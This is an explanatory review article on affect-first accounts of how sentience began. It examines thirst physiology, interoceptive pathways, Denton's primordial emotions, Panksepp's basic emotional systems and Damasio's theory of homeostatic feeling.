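# Did experience begin with bodily feeling? Affect-first accounts of the origin of sentience

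## What it means to say that bodily feeling came first

According to affect-first accounts, the first experiences in the history of life were feelings of the body's own condition, such as thirst, pain, breathlessness or ease, and seeing, hearing and thinking became conscious later. The physiologist Derek Denton argued for this view using thirst and air hunger, and the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp using the basic emotions that humans share with other mammals. The neurologist Antonio Damasio starts from the nervous system's contact with the living body, while the neuroscientist Björn Merker and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms tie feeling to the ranking of needs. Opponents of these accounts explain the origin of experience through perception, learning or social life instead.

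### A person who loses water

When someone walks for hours on a hot day without drinking, they sweat out proportionally more water than salt, so their blood grows more concentrated. Two small structures near the front of the brain, the organum vasculosum and the subfornical organ, can detect the change because they lack the barrier that seals most brain tissue off from the blood. *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) describes two pathways from these structures, mostly on evidence from rodents. One leads to cells that release the hormone vasopressin, which makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. The other runs through the thalamus to two regions of cortex, the insula and the cingulate, and gives rise to thirst. The walker doesn't feel the vasopressin but does feel the thirst, which is unpleasant and sends them looking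 for a drink.

Thirst and the unfelt response, the release of vasopressin, seem to begin at about the same concentration of dissolved particles in the blood. Hughes, Mythen and Montgomery (2018), in *The sensitivity of the human thirst response to changes in plasma osmolality*, pooled 12 trials with 167 participants, most of whom received a salt infusion over two hours and marked their thirst on a line as it grew. Vasopressin release began at 284.3 milliosmoles per kilogram (a measure of dissolved particles) and thirst at 285.2, a gap within the margin of error. Older figures put thirst later, which would fit the idea that it takes over when the kidneys can do no more. *Dehydration Influences Mood and Cognition* gives 284.7 for vasopressin release and about 294 for thirst.

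The disagreement may be partly about what counts as starting to feel thirsty. The pooled trials fitted a straight line through each person's scores and extended it back to zero, which gives lower thresholds than a single reading does. Still, in the best pooled evidence, thirst and the kidneys' response start at about the same point, which makes it hard to treat thirst as a late backup. The kidneys can slow the loss of water, but to replace it an animal has to find water and drink.

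Thirst also doesn't simply track how concentrated the blood is. Drinking quenches thirst tens of minutes before the water reaches the circulation, probably because signals from the mouth, throat and upper gut anticipate its arrival (Ryan, 2018, *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation*). During that time, the drinker no longer feels thirsty even though the blood is still too concentrated.

Every living thing has to manage its water, and dogs and rats release vasopressin and drink when their blood becomes more concentrated. The behaviour alone does not show at which step, or in which creatures, the feeling of thirst begins.

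### Terms

**Sentience** is the capacity to have experiences, above all experiences that feel good or bad. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, note that some writers use the word for any kind of experience, while others use it for something more basic, an organism's ability to sense whether its own states are good or bad. A creature that experienced colours but felt nothing as good or bad would be sentient only in the first sense. Affect-first theorists doubt that the first creatures to have experiences were like this.

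**Affect** covers states with a good or bad character, such as hunger, pain, fear and ease, and **valence** is that character. Thirst has negative valence, and the first gulp of water has positive valence. Whether a state can have valence without being felt is disputed, so "felt affect" is the safer phrase for the experience itself.

**Homeostasis** means keeping bodily variables, such as temperature or water content, within the limits that allow life. **Interoception** is the nervous system's sensing of the body's interior, and it need not involve any feeling. *Can Interoception Improve the Pragmatic Search for Biomarkers in Psychiatry?* defines it to include both conscious and non-conscious processing. Wang and Chang (2023), in *The Coding Logic of Interoception*, suggest that the brain has little need to consciously perceive most signals from inside the body, because they are more predictable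 than events outside. The vasopressin response is interoception in the service of homeostasis, and as far as anyone can tell it is not felt. So evidence that an animal senses and regulates its interior, which is easy to find, does not settle whether the animal feels anything.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Bodily feeling came first" can be a claim about history, that the earliest creatures to experience anything experienced the state of their own bodies. It can also be a claim about dependence, that seeing a tree or following an argument is conscious today only because bodily feeling underlies it. Or it can be a claim about purpose, that feeling exists because it helps animals regulate their bodies.

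Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, make all three claims. They treat feelings such as hunger and well-being as the foundation of subjectivity. They call perception, reasoning and language the "modern mind" because these evolved later, and they argue that consciousness serves to keep the body in balance. The three claims are consistent with one another, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

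Bodily feeling could have come first historically without later forms of experience depending on it. Fitch and colleagues use feathers to separate past from present functions. Dinosaurs had feathers before any of them flew, and ostriches kept theirs after their ancestors stopped flying. Similarly, thirst or pain could have been the oldest experience, while vision became conscious later through its own mechanisms. In that case, a person who somehow lost all bodily feeling would still see consciously, and this would not count against the historical claim.

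Conscious experience could just as easily depend on bodily feeling now without having begun with it. Humans die within minutes without working lungs, yet animals lived for a very long time before any of them had lungs. Perhaps experience began with sensing light and touch, and evolution later rebuilt the brain so that everything conscious now depends on bodily feeling. Or perhaps feeling the body and perceiving the world began together, each needing the other, so neither came first.

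The purpose of thirst may be to make animals drink, even if the first experience was of a patch of light and seeing light doesn't depend on thirst. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich, whose argument Fitch and colleagues summarise, points out that one kind of consciousness, sensory or affective, could be an adaptation and the other its by-product. So the earliest feelings might have been bodily without natural selection having favoured them for anything. Kristin Andrews and Noam Miller propose a different purpose. They hypothesise that social coordination drove the evolution of sentience, because separation from the group felt bad and reunion felt good.

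The claim about purpose needs a further argument that the others do not. Fitch and colleagues stress that natural selection acts only on outward results, so a feeling that changed nothing in behaviour could not have spread because of its usefulness. Anyone who says that thirst evolved to regulate water therefore needs to explain what felt thirst achieves that an unfelt drive to drink would not. Singer and Damasio answer that feelings could not guide an organism's responses if the organism did not know of them. This looks wrong as a general rule about regulation, since vasopressin adjusts the kidneys without anyone's knowledge. It is more plausible for responses that engage the outside world, such as finding water in unfamiliar country, where a fixed reflex is not enough. One of the main disagreements between the accounts is whether such flexibility requires feeling.

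### The route of a bodily signal

Where feeling begins in vertebrates is partly a question of anatomy. Sensors inside the brain detect the blood's concentration directly, which is unusual. Most bodily signals have to travel further, as those from a stretched stomach do.

The signal can leave the stomach by the vagus nerve or by fibres that enter the spinal cord. The vagus connects the brainstem with the heart, the lungs and most of the gut, and about 80 per cent of its fibres carry signals towards the brain. Many of the spinal fibres end in lamina I, a thin layer at the back of the cord's grey matter. As a rough rule, the vagus carries signals within the normal range and the spinal cord carries pain and other signs of damage, though Wang and Chang warn of many exceptions.

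The vagus ends mainly in the **nucleus of the solitary tract**, in the lowest part of the brainstem. This nucleus also receives input from lamina I, and its cells form a coarse map of the organs. It can respond to its input without involving higher brain regions. When blood pressure rises, for example, it activates neighbouring cells that slow the heart, and people do not notice this happening.

From there, signals travel up to the **parabrachial nucleus** in the upper pons. *The Coding Logic of Interoception* describes cells in this nucleus that respond to a distended gut and can make an animal refuse food. Different groups of cells may handle good and bad signals. A chemical that causes nausea excites cells connected to the amygdala, while a hormone that signals fullness excites cells elsewhere in the nucleus. This sorting resembles valence, but recordings from the cells can't show whether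 the animal feels it.

The **periaqueductal grey**, a sleeve of midbrain tissue around a narrow fluid channel, takes part in pain, defence and bodily regulation. It receives fibres from lamina I and, according to *The physiology, anatomy and stimulation of the vagus nerve in epilepsy*, directly from the nucleus of the solitary tract. The **hypothalamus**, further forward, controls the release of hormones and helps regulate hunger, thirst and temperature. It has its own sensors, so ghrelin, a hormone from the empty stomach, can act on its cells through the blood.

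The **thalamus** passes signals from these lower structures to the cortex. In primates, some signals take a shorter route. *The Organization of the Primate Insular Cortex* traces fibres from lamina I and the nucleus of the solitary tract directly to the thalamus, and from there to the **insula**, a region of cortex folded inside the groove at the side of the brain. The stations therefore form a branching network, and a signal can bypass some of them.

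The reviewed studies suggest that when researchers cool a person's skin, activity at the back of the insula follows the temperature itself, while activity towards the front follows more closely how cool the person says it feels. This is a correlation with reports, so the insula may produce the feeling or may only make a feeling from lower in the brain available for description. We should also be cautious about the map itself, because much of it comes from tracing fibres in rats and cats. *The solitary nucleus connectivity to key autonomic regions in humans* reports good agreement among animal studies on connections inside the brainstem, but much weaker evidence for those that run further up.

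### Four candidate thresholds

The relevant dates are rough. The oldest widely accepted fossil traces of cells are about 3.5 billion years old, and genetic estimates put the common ancestor of living things some hundreds of millions of years earlier. Nervous systems probably appeared around 600 million years ago, but that date is very uncertain because soft tissue rarely fossilises and biologists disagree over whether neurons evolved once or twice. The earliest good vertebrate fossils, small jawless fishes from southern China, are about 520 million years old. Mammals appeared a little over 200 million years ago.

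The view that puts the start of feeling earliest attributes it to **every cell**. A bacterium in salty water loses water, as the walker does, and responds by taking in potassium and building up dissolved molecules that draw water back. If this regulation involves feeling, then sentience is as old as life and doesn't require a nervous system. But human kidney cells also regulate themselves all day, and the person they belong to feels none of it. A defender of this view has to explain how the feelings of cells, if there are any, relate to the thirst of the whole animal.

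A second proposal is that feeling requires **only a nervous system**, which would include jellyfish but exclude sponges and plants. Neurons let distant parts of a body affect one another quickly, which gives some sense to the idea that a body as a whole is in a good or bad way. But the blood-pressure loop runs through neurons and nobody feels it, so neural signalling about the body is not enough, at least in humans. A supporter could reply that the loop is an unfelt part of a system that feels as a whole.

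On the third proposal, feeling begins with **competing needs**. A thirsty animal that smells a predator at the waterhole must weigh two things that have no common unit. The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that valence supplies the unit, and Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch, whose work Fitch and colleagues introduce, build on him. Brown and Birch look for flexible trade-offs, because even bacteria trade one chemical against another in ways that natural selection explains without any feeling. Hermit crabs adjust their decisions about leaving a shell to circumstances, whereas the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has a nervous system, seems to make its trade-offs in a comparatively fixed way. This threshold has no precise date. Merker and Solms place the ranking of needs in the upper brainstem, whose basic plan all vertebrates share. That would make feeling at least 520 million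 years old in the vertebrate line, but crabs and other invertebrates are a separate case.

The latest candidate is **a cortex**. Fitch and colleagues note that neocortex, the layered tissue that makes up most of the human cortex, occurs only in mammals, so a theory that ties experience to the tissue itself excludes fishes, frogs and birds. A theory that ties it to what the tissue computes can include birds, since their forebrains perform similar computations with a different layout. The earliest and latest thresholds are more than three billion years apart, and an affect-first theorist could in principle accept either. Someone who thinks that experience requires a cortex can still hold that the first experiences were of thirst and pain, since one route from the brain's water sensors ends in the insula, which is part of the cortex. The disputes about when feeling began and what was felt first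 are connected mainly through the brainstem. If the upper brainstem is enough for feeling, bodily states are the obvious candidates for its earliest content, because so much of the input there concerns the body.

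## Denton and Panksepp: thirst, air hunger and basic emotions as the first experiences

Derek Denton, an Australian physiologist who died in 2022, studied the importance of salt to wild animals. According to the Royal Society, this work grew into an investigation of animal consciousness. A chapter of his book *The Primordial Emotions* (2005) discusses elephants that mine salt, and their intentions. An animal short of salt or water has to want the missing substance and go and get it, and Denton thought that the first experiences were wants of this kind.

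### A sensation and an intention

Denton, McKinley and colleagues (2008), in *The role of primordial emotions in the evolutionary origin of consciousness*, use the term **primordial emotion** for the subjective side of an instinct that serves homeostasis. It consists of a specific sensation, which becomes imperious when severe, and a compelling intention to do whatever relieves it. Severe thirst makes an animal intend specifically to drink, not to eat or mate. A person who is suffocating feels air hunger, which is like being about to die, and fights for breath. At full strength, a primordial emotion can take up all of someone's attention and override any other plan.

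The list also includes hunger, pain, cravings for particular minerals, the urge to urinate, sleepiness after long deprivation and sexual arousal. Sensors inside the body trigger most of these. Denton and his colleagues put fear, anger, love and disgust in another group, because something the animal sees, hears or smells usually triggers them. They admit that any such division is partly arbitrary.

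By this definition, an unfelt drive to drink is not a primordial emotion, even if it works well. Watching an animal drink is therefore not enough to establish that it has primordial emotions, and Denton needs some other reason to think they are evolutionarily old.

### The case for bodily threats

Denton's argument is mostly about survival. He thinks consciousness spread because animals that could weigh their options were less likely to be killed than animals acting by reflex. A shortage of water, air or food threatens an animal's life, so natural selection would have strongly favoured anything that improved the response. Reflex circuits in the lower and middle parts of the brain already handled such shortages. As the front of the brain grew, these circuits and the system that keeps the brain aroused became linked to newer regions, including the insula and the cingulate cortex (a band on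 the inner face of each hemisphere). Denton and colleagues propose that the response became a feeling at this stage. Their example is an animal drying out in the heat that sets off for a waterhole it can't see but remembers. They take its goal and plan as a sign that it has a mind.

They suggest that a fish drinking salt water may do so purely by reflex, and that felt thirst came when vertebrates moved onto dry land and had to look for water. That would make felt thirst a little under 400 million years old, more than 100 million years younger than the earliest vertebrate fossils. But by the same reasoning, a felt hunger for oxygen could be much older than thirst, because a fish in stagnant water is short of oxygen and has to find better water, perhaps by a route it hasn't used before.

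Danger alone can't explain why bodily feeling would come before sight. A predator kills faster than thirst does, and an animal usually detects it with its eyes, ears or nose. Reflexes also handle some emergencies very well because they are fast. The argument depends instead on the need for flexible action, such as walking to a remembered waterhole. However, an animal that does this must also keep track of places and routes. Denton could reply that it did so unconsciously and that only its thirst was conscious. This is possible, but the survival argument doesn't establish it.

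The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman argued instead that consciousness began when brains could combine sights, sounds and smells into a scene. Denton's group call his theory top-down, because it starts with the brain's integration of signals from the outside world, and their own bottom-up. The theories overlap, since Edelman's scene depends on a memory of past rewards and punishments, but they differ on whether an animal could have felt thirst before it could experience a scene.

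### Scanning thirst

Denton also tried to find out where in the human brain thirst becomes conscious. In *Neuroimaging of genesis and satiation of thirst and an interoceptor-driven theory*, Denton, Shade and colleagues (1999) made ten men thirsty by infusing their veins with a salt solution more than three times as concentrated as hospital saline. They measured blood flow in the brain with positron emission tomography (PET), assuming that blood flow rises where neurons are more active. They scanned the men at maximum thirst, again after the men had rinsed their mouths with water without swallowing, and then 3, 14, 45 and 60 minutes after the men had drunk as much as they wanted.

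At maximum thirst, blood flow rose significantly in 13 brain sites and fell in nine. These included parts of the cingulate cortex, the parahippocampal gyrus (cortex on the underside of the temporal lobe), the insula, the thalamus, the amygdala and the midbrain. Rinsing the mouth lowered the men's thirst ratings by 33 per cent, so a dry mouth adds to thirst but is not the main cause. Denton's group point out that sheep, cattle and camels get very thirsty although saliva keeps their mouths wet. Drinking brought the ratings back to baseline within about three minutes.

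Thirst stops before the water reaches the blood, so the scans taken just after drinking are the most useful. Regions that produce the feeling should no longer be active then, while regions that respond to the blood still should be. Brodmann's area 32, towards the front of the cingulate cortex, behaved like a region that produces the feeling. It was active at maximum thirst, stayed active after the rinse and was no longer active three minutes after the drink. However, the region whose blood flow followed the thirst ratings most closely across all the scans was further back, in the posterior cingulate.

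PET did not pick up the brain's water sensors, which are small. Egan, Silk and colleagues (2003), in *Neural correlates of the emergence of consciousness of thirst*, repeated the infusion and also scanned four people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which has finer resolution. This time they saw activity in the front wall of the third ventricle, the fluid-filled space next to the sensors. When the volunteers drank, the signal in the anterior cingulate dropped sharply along with their thirst, but the signal in the ventricle wall hardly changed.

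Four people is a small sample, but later imaging has repeatedly linked reported thirst to roughly the same part of the cingulate cortex. Denton's group also cite some causal evidence from a 1968 study, in which electrical stimulation of the anterior cingulate made monkeys drink, although only after two to five minutes, so the effect may be indirect. It is harder to say what the cingulate activity contributes, because after drinking the men lost the sensation of thirst, the intention to drink and any reason to keep attending to their mouths within the same few minutes. The scans can't separate these changes, so they can't show which part of a primordial emotion the activity belongs to.

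### Scanning air hunger

In *Neuroimaging of cerebral activations and deactivations associated with hypercapnia* (2001), Brannan, Liotti and colleagues produced air hunger in nine young adults by having them inhale carbon dioxide. They compared the scans with those from three other conditions: breathing a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen through the same apparatus, breathing at a set pace, and resting with the eyes closed. During air hunger, activity appeared in the pons and midbrain, including the parabrachial nucleus and the periaqueductal grey, and in the hypothalamus, the amygdala, the cingulate cortex and the front of the insula. Activity fell strongly in the prefrontal cortex and in other parts of the cingulate. Denton's group think these falls may mean that extreme air hunger suppresses thinking.

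Carbon dioxide makes people breathe harder as well as feel breathless, and it widens the brain's blood vessels, which complicates imaging that measures blood flow. Liotti, Brannan and colleagues (2001), in *Brain responses associated with consciousness of breathlessness (air hunger)*, therefore held the carbon dioxide level constant and changed only the breathing equipment. Volunteers felt more air hunger through a face mask than through a mouthpiece, and brain activity differed between the two conditions in the cingulate cortex, insula, amygdala, hypothalamus and midbrain. A mask also feels different on the face, but the brain activity that tracked volunteers' ratings of breathlessness showed the same pattern.

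In *Breathlessness in humans activates insular cortex*, Banzett, Mulnier and colleagues (2000) held oxygen and carbon dioxide constant while making people breathe less than they wanted to. This caused severe air hunger, and they report activation in the insula. So some of the brainstem activity in the carbon dioxide scans may have come from the gas or from the work of breathing. This inference is tentative, because PET is poor at detecting small groups of cells in the brainstem and could easily have missed activity there.

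### What scans of adults can show about origins

Scans like these can separate brain activity in a living person that follows a feeling from activity that follows blood chemistry. Denton's group go further, observing that thirst and air hunger involve evolutionarily ancient parts of the brain and taking this to fit the idea that such feelings were the first dim awareness.

The inference is weak. An old region can take on new functions, as feathers did, and the human insula and cingulate have had hundreds of millions of years to change. Old regions are also active in other emotions. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that deep parts of the brain, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, responded when Damasio's team asked people to recall emotional episodes from their own lives. If activity in old regions showed that a feeling was old, it would also show that fear and anger are about as old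 as thirst.

Thirst also activates newer regions of the brain. Egan's team found strong responses in the middle and inferior frontal gyri, which are part of the neocortex. In *Human thirst behavior requires transformation of sensory inputs by intrinsic brain networks* (2022), a statistical analysis of brain scans traced a path from a water-sensitive nucleus near the front of the hypothalamus, through three large cortical networks, to the intention to drink. Adults can remember their last glass of water and rate their thirst, and these abilities probably account for some of the activity in the scans.

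The larger difficulty is that every volunteer had a complete human brain and had been seeing and hearing consciously since infancy. Their scans show how thirst fits into a mind that already has other kinds of experience, not whether some ancestor felt thirst before it saw anything. Denton's group say that imaging other animals while their bodily state changes will probably be essential. If the rinse-and-drink pattern appeared in birds and reptiles as well as mammals, the machinery behind it would very likely be older than mammals. Someone who doubts that reptiles feel thirst could still argue that the pattern occurs in them without any feeling.

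### Panksepp's classes and systems

Jaak Panksepp approached the same question through the emotions of laboratory animals, and coined the name "affective neuroscience" for the field. He sorted affects into three classes. *The Influences of Emotion on Learning and Memory* gives hunger and thirst as examples of homeostatic affects, pain, taste, temperature and disgust as examples of sensory affects, and fear, anger, joy and distress as examples of emotional affects. Panksepp's classes divide affects differently from Denton's, and the two sometimes use the word "emotion" for different things.

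| Feeling | Denton | Panksepp |
|---|---|---|
| Thirst, hunger | Primordial emotion | Homeostatic affect |
| Pain | Primordial emotion | Sensory affect |
| Sexual arousal | Primordial emotion | Emotional affect |
| Disgust | Emotion triggered by the distance senses | Sensory affect |
| Fear, rage | Emotion triggered by the distance senses | Emotional affect |
| Playfulness, affection | Emotion triggered by the distance senses | Emotional affect |

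Most of Panksepp's work was on the emotional class. Panksepp (2011), in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, describes seven basic systems, each with its own circuits below the neocortex. He wrote their names in capitals to show that he meant brain systems, not the everyday words. SEEKING drives animals to explore and look for resources, RAGE to fight for them, FEAR to escape danger and LUST to mate. CARE makes parents look after their young, PANIC/GRIEF produces distress at separation, and PLAY makes young animals chase and wrestle.

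Panksepp arrived at his list of basic emotions by stimulating the brain, giving drugs and making lesions. Davis and Montag (2019), in *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, recount how he noticed that withdrawal from opioids resembles the distress of a broken relationship, and how his group then found that low doses of morphine quieted the cries of puppies separated from company. He listed four emotional systems in 1982 and seven by 1998. He left out social dominance for lack of evidence, and although he wrote about hunger at length, he did not class it as an emotion.

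Not all seven of Panksepp's emotional systems could have produced the first experiences. Davis and Montag link CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY to the social life of mammals, so these are probably no older than mammals. SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR and LUST are better candidates, because every vertebrate has to find food, defend itself and breed. Panksepp reports corresponding circuits in all the vertebrates tested, but most of those were mammals.

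### Working for a current

Panksepp's strongest evidence comes from stimulating animals' brains with electrodes. In his doctoral research, current at some sites made a rat attack another rat in apparent fury, while current at other sites made it quietly bite a mouse, as a predator would. When the rats could control the current, they worked to switch off the stimulation that produced the furious attack and to get more of the stimulation that produced the quiet bite, which researchers later traced to the SEEKING system. Animals also return to places where they have had the kind of stimulation they work to get and avoid places where they have had the kind they work to stop.

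Behaviourist psychologists defined a reward as whatever makes an animal repeat what it has just done, which doesn't explain why the animal repeats it. Panksepp's explanation is that rewards feel good and punishments feel bad. He thinks the electrode experiments support this particularly well because they involve no food, water or painful object. The stimulation changes only the activity in the animal's brain, and the animal works for more or tries to escape. People who receive stimulation at comparable sites report comparable feelings. Since the circuits correspond across mammals, Panksepp concludes that other mammals have these feelings too. He says the conclusion would be in doubt if researchers could routinely show that rewards and punishments are unconscious in humans, but that no such body of data exists.

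The experiments show that the deep circuits do more than trigger movements, since a rat whose jaw had merely been made to bite would have no reason to seek out the current again. They are weaker evidence that the rat feels anything. An animal might learn from an internal signal of good or bad that it does not feel, and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux distinguishes the circuits that control defensive behaviour from conscious fear.

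The human reports don't settle the question either. The people who gave them had a working cortex, and the stimulated sites send signals up to it, so the cortex may have turned those signals into a feeling. Panksepp calls this a second-best hypothesis because it adds a step that the evidence doesn't require. Simplicity does count in his favour, but the connections to the cortex exist in any case, so his opponents don't have to assume any extra ones. In the thirst scans, moreover, activity at a deep site continued after the feeling had gone. Panksepp could reply that the water sensors only detect the need and that the feeling arises in neighbouring circuits, which the scans were too coarse to rule out.

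Whether an animal works to turn a current on or off also shows only whether it finds the current good or bad. Rats escape stimulation of RAGE and of FEAR in much the same way, so this test cannot show that there are seven different feelings. Some evidence does suggest that the states differ, since rats can learn to tell stimulation of the hypothalamus from stimulation of the septal region, and animals can tell the effects of morphine from those of cocaine. Davis and Montag, who are sympathetic to Panksepp, say that much more research is needed to be sure how many distinct primary affects there are.

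### Sensation, action and the cortex

Denton and Panksepp agree that the first experiences were affective and depended on the lower parts of the brain, but they disagree about what those experiences were like. For Denton, the sensation came first and caused the intention. A body short of water produced thirst, and thirst made the animal seek water. Panksepp's 1998 account, as Denton and colleagues summarise it, starts with movement. Primitive motor areas in the middle of the brainstem produced a basic sense of self, and affective feelings arose from an animal's readiness to act.

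Denton's group object by citing patients with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious even though damage to the front of the pons has left them almost unable to move. Destruction of the grey matter around the brain's central channel, together with the arousal system, instead causes coma. I don't think this is evidence against Panksepp, because he places his primitive motor areas in that grey matter, and locked-in patients still have them. Similarly, in a 1990 experiment by Banzett's group, volunteers still felt air hunger after a drug had blocked all their muscles. This shows that air hunger doesn't depend on movement, but the volunteers' brains may still have been issuing the command to breathe.

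Panksepp later moved closer to Denton. In a 2007 passage quoted by Denton's group, he describes the upper brainstem as three concentric circles. Detectors of bodily need are innermost, the emotional systems surround them, and processes that deal with the outside world form the outer ring. He suggests that the inner layers were the foundation for the outer ones, and that the detectors regulate the emotional systems next to them. On this view, a thirsty animal's need detectors might excite SEEKING, and the two together would closely resemble Denton's sensation and intention. The remaining dispute is whether need detection was ever felt by itself.

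Whether thirst or a basic emotion came first matters for the claim that *bodily* feeling came first, because thirst is about the state of the body, while fear is usually about something outside it, such as a predator. If the first experience was an urge to flee or to explore, affect would still have come first, but Denton would be wrong about which affect it was. Neither man's evidence settles the order. Denton scanned living subjects, not their ancestors, and Panksepp's electrode experiments show that emotional circuits carry value in living mammals, but not that they did so before thirst.

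Denton and Panksepp disagree more sharply about the role of the cortex. In Denton's theory, bodily reflexes become feelings once they are linked to the insula, the cingulate and other early cortex, and he thinks the most likely seat of conscious thirst is in the cortex. But he isn't firmly committed to the cortex being necessary, since he takes seriously the possibility that children born with almost no cortex are conscious. Panksepp is firm that the neocortex is not needed. He thinks raw feelings arise below it, and that it regulates them and adds thoughts about them. *The neuroevolutionary sources of mind* places the first glimmers of consciousness in the middle of the brainstem. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (2025) draws on Denton's primordial emotions to propose an early, basic form of consciousness but, like Panksepp, places its origin outside the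 cortex.

Some of the disagreement between Denton and Panksepp comes from the word "cortex". Much of the cortex Denton has in mind is older than neocortex and has fewer layers, and parts of it can remain after an animal's neocortex is removed. So an animal that still seems to have feelings after this operation is a problem for anyone who locates feeling in the neocortex, but not necessarily for Denton.

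## Damasio: feeling as the nervous system's contact with the living body

Denton looked for the places in the brain where thirst becomes conscious, and Panksepp for the circuits that make a state good or bad. Antonio Damasio has concentrated on why an animal feels the signals from its body at all. He argues that the nerves serving the body's interior are physically open to the blood and tissue around them, so body and nervous system mix in a way they don't in sight or hearing.

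### Feelings, images and a point of view

Damasio has developed the theory with several co-authors, most often the neuroscientist Hanna Damasio. In *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, Damasio and Damasio (2024) call **homeostatic feelings** the "inaugural" events of consciousness. They mean experiences of how well the body is regulating itself. Some are strong, such as hunger, thirst, pain and malaise, and others are faint, such as the feelings of breathing, body temperature and the heartbeat. The faint ones are important to the theory because a waking person always has some sense of being alive, whereas thirst comes and goes. *Consciousness begins with feeling, not thinking*, also by Damasio and Damasio, treats even this bare sense of existing as a homeostatic feeling.

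Singer and Damasio describe the feelings of emotions, such as fear, as patterns of homeostatic change. Part of being afraid of a predator is feeling one's heart speed up. If so, it matters less whether thirst or a basic emotion came first, because even if the first experience was fear, it would have been a feeling of the body. Panksepp's rats, however, worked to escape an electric current applied directly to the brain's fear circuits. Damasio could reply that the current also affects the heart and breathing, and that the rats felt those changes.

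Bodily feeling is one part of the full theory of consciousness. USC Dornsife's *Homeostatic Feelings and the Emergence of Consciousness*, a summary from the Damasios' university, lists a continuous supply of bodily feelings, sensory images that have a perspective, and the joining of the two. The walker from the first section feels thirsty and sees a pool from a particular spot. Joining the thirst and the image makes the pool something that this thirsty walker sees from that spot.

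It is less clear whether feeling is conscious before the other parts are in place. Singer and Damasio call homeostatic feelings "spontaneously conscious" but reserve "consciousness proper" for feeling combined with perception, thought and language. If consciousness required this combination, the first conscious creature would also have needed conscious senses, and experience would not have begun with bodily feeling alone. Damasio's settled view seems to be that feeling is enough. According to Closer To Truth's *Damasio’s Homeostatic Feelings and Emergence of Consciousness*, he assumes that consciousness emerged when homeostatic feelings first arose.

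On this view, images could even be older than feelings. In a review, the psychologist Lars-Gunnar Lundh (2025) quotes Damasio's 2021 book *Feeling and Knowing: Making Minds Conscious*, which says that without consciousness images would still flow through our minds but would not be connected to us as individuals. Very old fossil eyes are therefore no evidence against Damasio, because he can say that the animals saw without experiencing anything, but fossils can't support him either.

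Damasio did not always think feelings are conscious in themselves. In 1999 he described a **protoself**, a set of brain maps that unconsciously track the body's state, and he thought consciousness began when the brain registered how an object changed those maps. He also wrote that we are probably not conscious of all our feelings, since people sometimes realise they have been anxious for a while. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* credits Panksepp's findings with moving Damasio's theory from the cortex to the brainstem. Damasio also cites patients who kept their feelings after losing the insula on both sides. By 2010 he was writing of **primordial feelings**, wordless experiences of one's own living body that continue whenever one is awake.

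In the 2021 book, Damasio says that all feelings are conscious. Lundh finds this confusing, because the same book places feeling at an earlier stage of evolution than consciousness. The claim also doesn't explain the case of the anxious person. Damasio could say that only the bodily state was there all along, and that the feeling began when the person noticed it. But then "all feelings are conscious" is a decision about how to use the word "feeling", and we still need to know what turns an unfelt bodily state into a felt one.

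### Covert and overt regulation

In Damasio's view, bacteria and plants keep themselves alive without knowing anything about it. He calls this **covert** regulation. Regulation becomes **overt** when an organism experiences its own condition and can choose what to do about it. The walker's release of vasopressin is covert, while the search for water is overt. Damasio and Damasio think that a bacterium's intelligence belongs more to its species than to the individual, presumably because natural selection shaped its responses in advance. In *Sensing is a far cry from sentience*, Damasio and Damasio (2023) use the distinction between covert and overt regulation to argue against claims that plants are sentient and to reject the psychologist Arthur Reber's view that single cells are conscious.

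They hold that overt regulation requires a nervous system because only a nervous system can represent the body. Representing here means making maps and images, in which the activity of some cells stands for the state of other parts of the organism. A bacterium responds to salt, but it has no image of itself in salty water.

Whether this excludes bacteria depends on how rich a representation has to be. *Escherichia coli* steers by comparing the current concentration of a chemical with the concentration a few seconds ago, so something inside the cell represents the earlier concentration. To exclude bacteria, Damasio needs a stronger notion of representation, such as a map of the whole body. But a map isn't sufficient for feeling, since the nucleus of the solitary tract has one and much of its activity produces no feeling.

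In the Nautilus interview *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), Damasio describes the simplest conscious creature as one with a nervous system inside a body. He includes all mammals and birds, fish, and probably most reptiles. *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard* (Cooperman, 2026), an essay on Damasio's latest book, adds that a bumblebee's small ganglia are enough. Taken literally, Damasio's minimum also covers the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. The scientific papers make narrower claims. The university's summary presents the hypothesis as one about mammals, and the 2024 paper stops at vertebrates. Most of the physiological evidence also comes from mammals, so it gives little support to the claim about simpler animals.

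### The physiology of mingling

Carvalho and Damasio (2019) set out an early version of the mechanism in *Non-Synaptic Transmission and the Foundations of Affect*. Neuroscientists mostly study synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to the next. Carvalho and Damasio pointed to evidence that cells signalled in other ways before synapses evolved, and still commonly do so in the nerves that serve the body's interior. Damasio and Damasio now call the result a "co-mingling" of body and nervous system, and consider it the main feature responsible for feelings. Singer and Damasio describe the mechanism's parts in most detail.

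The first is the lack of insulation. Myelin, a fatty sheath around many nerve fibres, speeds up signals and seals the fibre off from its surroundings except at small gaps. In mammals about 80 per cent of the fibres in the vagus nerve have no myelin and the rest have little. They lie packed together in bundles, and some have receptors along their length as well as at their ends. This anatomy is well established. Signals travel at roughly 1 to 8 metres per second in these fibres, compared with 14 to 60 in the well-insulated fibres that carry touch. Damasio thinks the fibres stayed bare because this lets them sample the chemistry around them. Another possibility is that myelin takes resources to make and its benefits outweigh this only on thicker fibres.

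Bare fibres can take part in **volume transmission**, in which a chemical drifts through the fluid between cells and acts on any cell with the right receptor. Experiments have shown that at least six substances act on vagal neurons, including serotonin, acetylcholine and vasopressin. This is good evidence that the nerve is open to its surroundings, but weaker evidence about feeling, because many chemical signals in the body go unfelt. Singer and Damasio also acknowledge that few studies have characterised the molecules involved.

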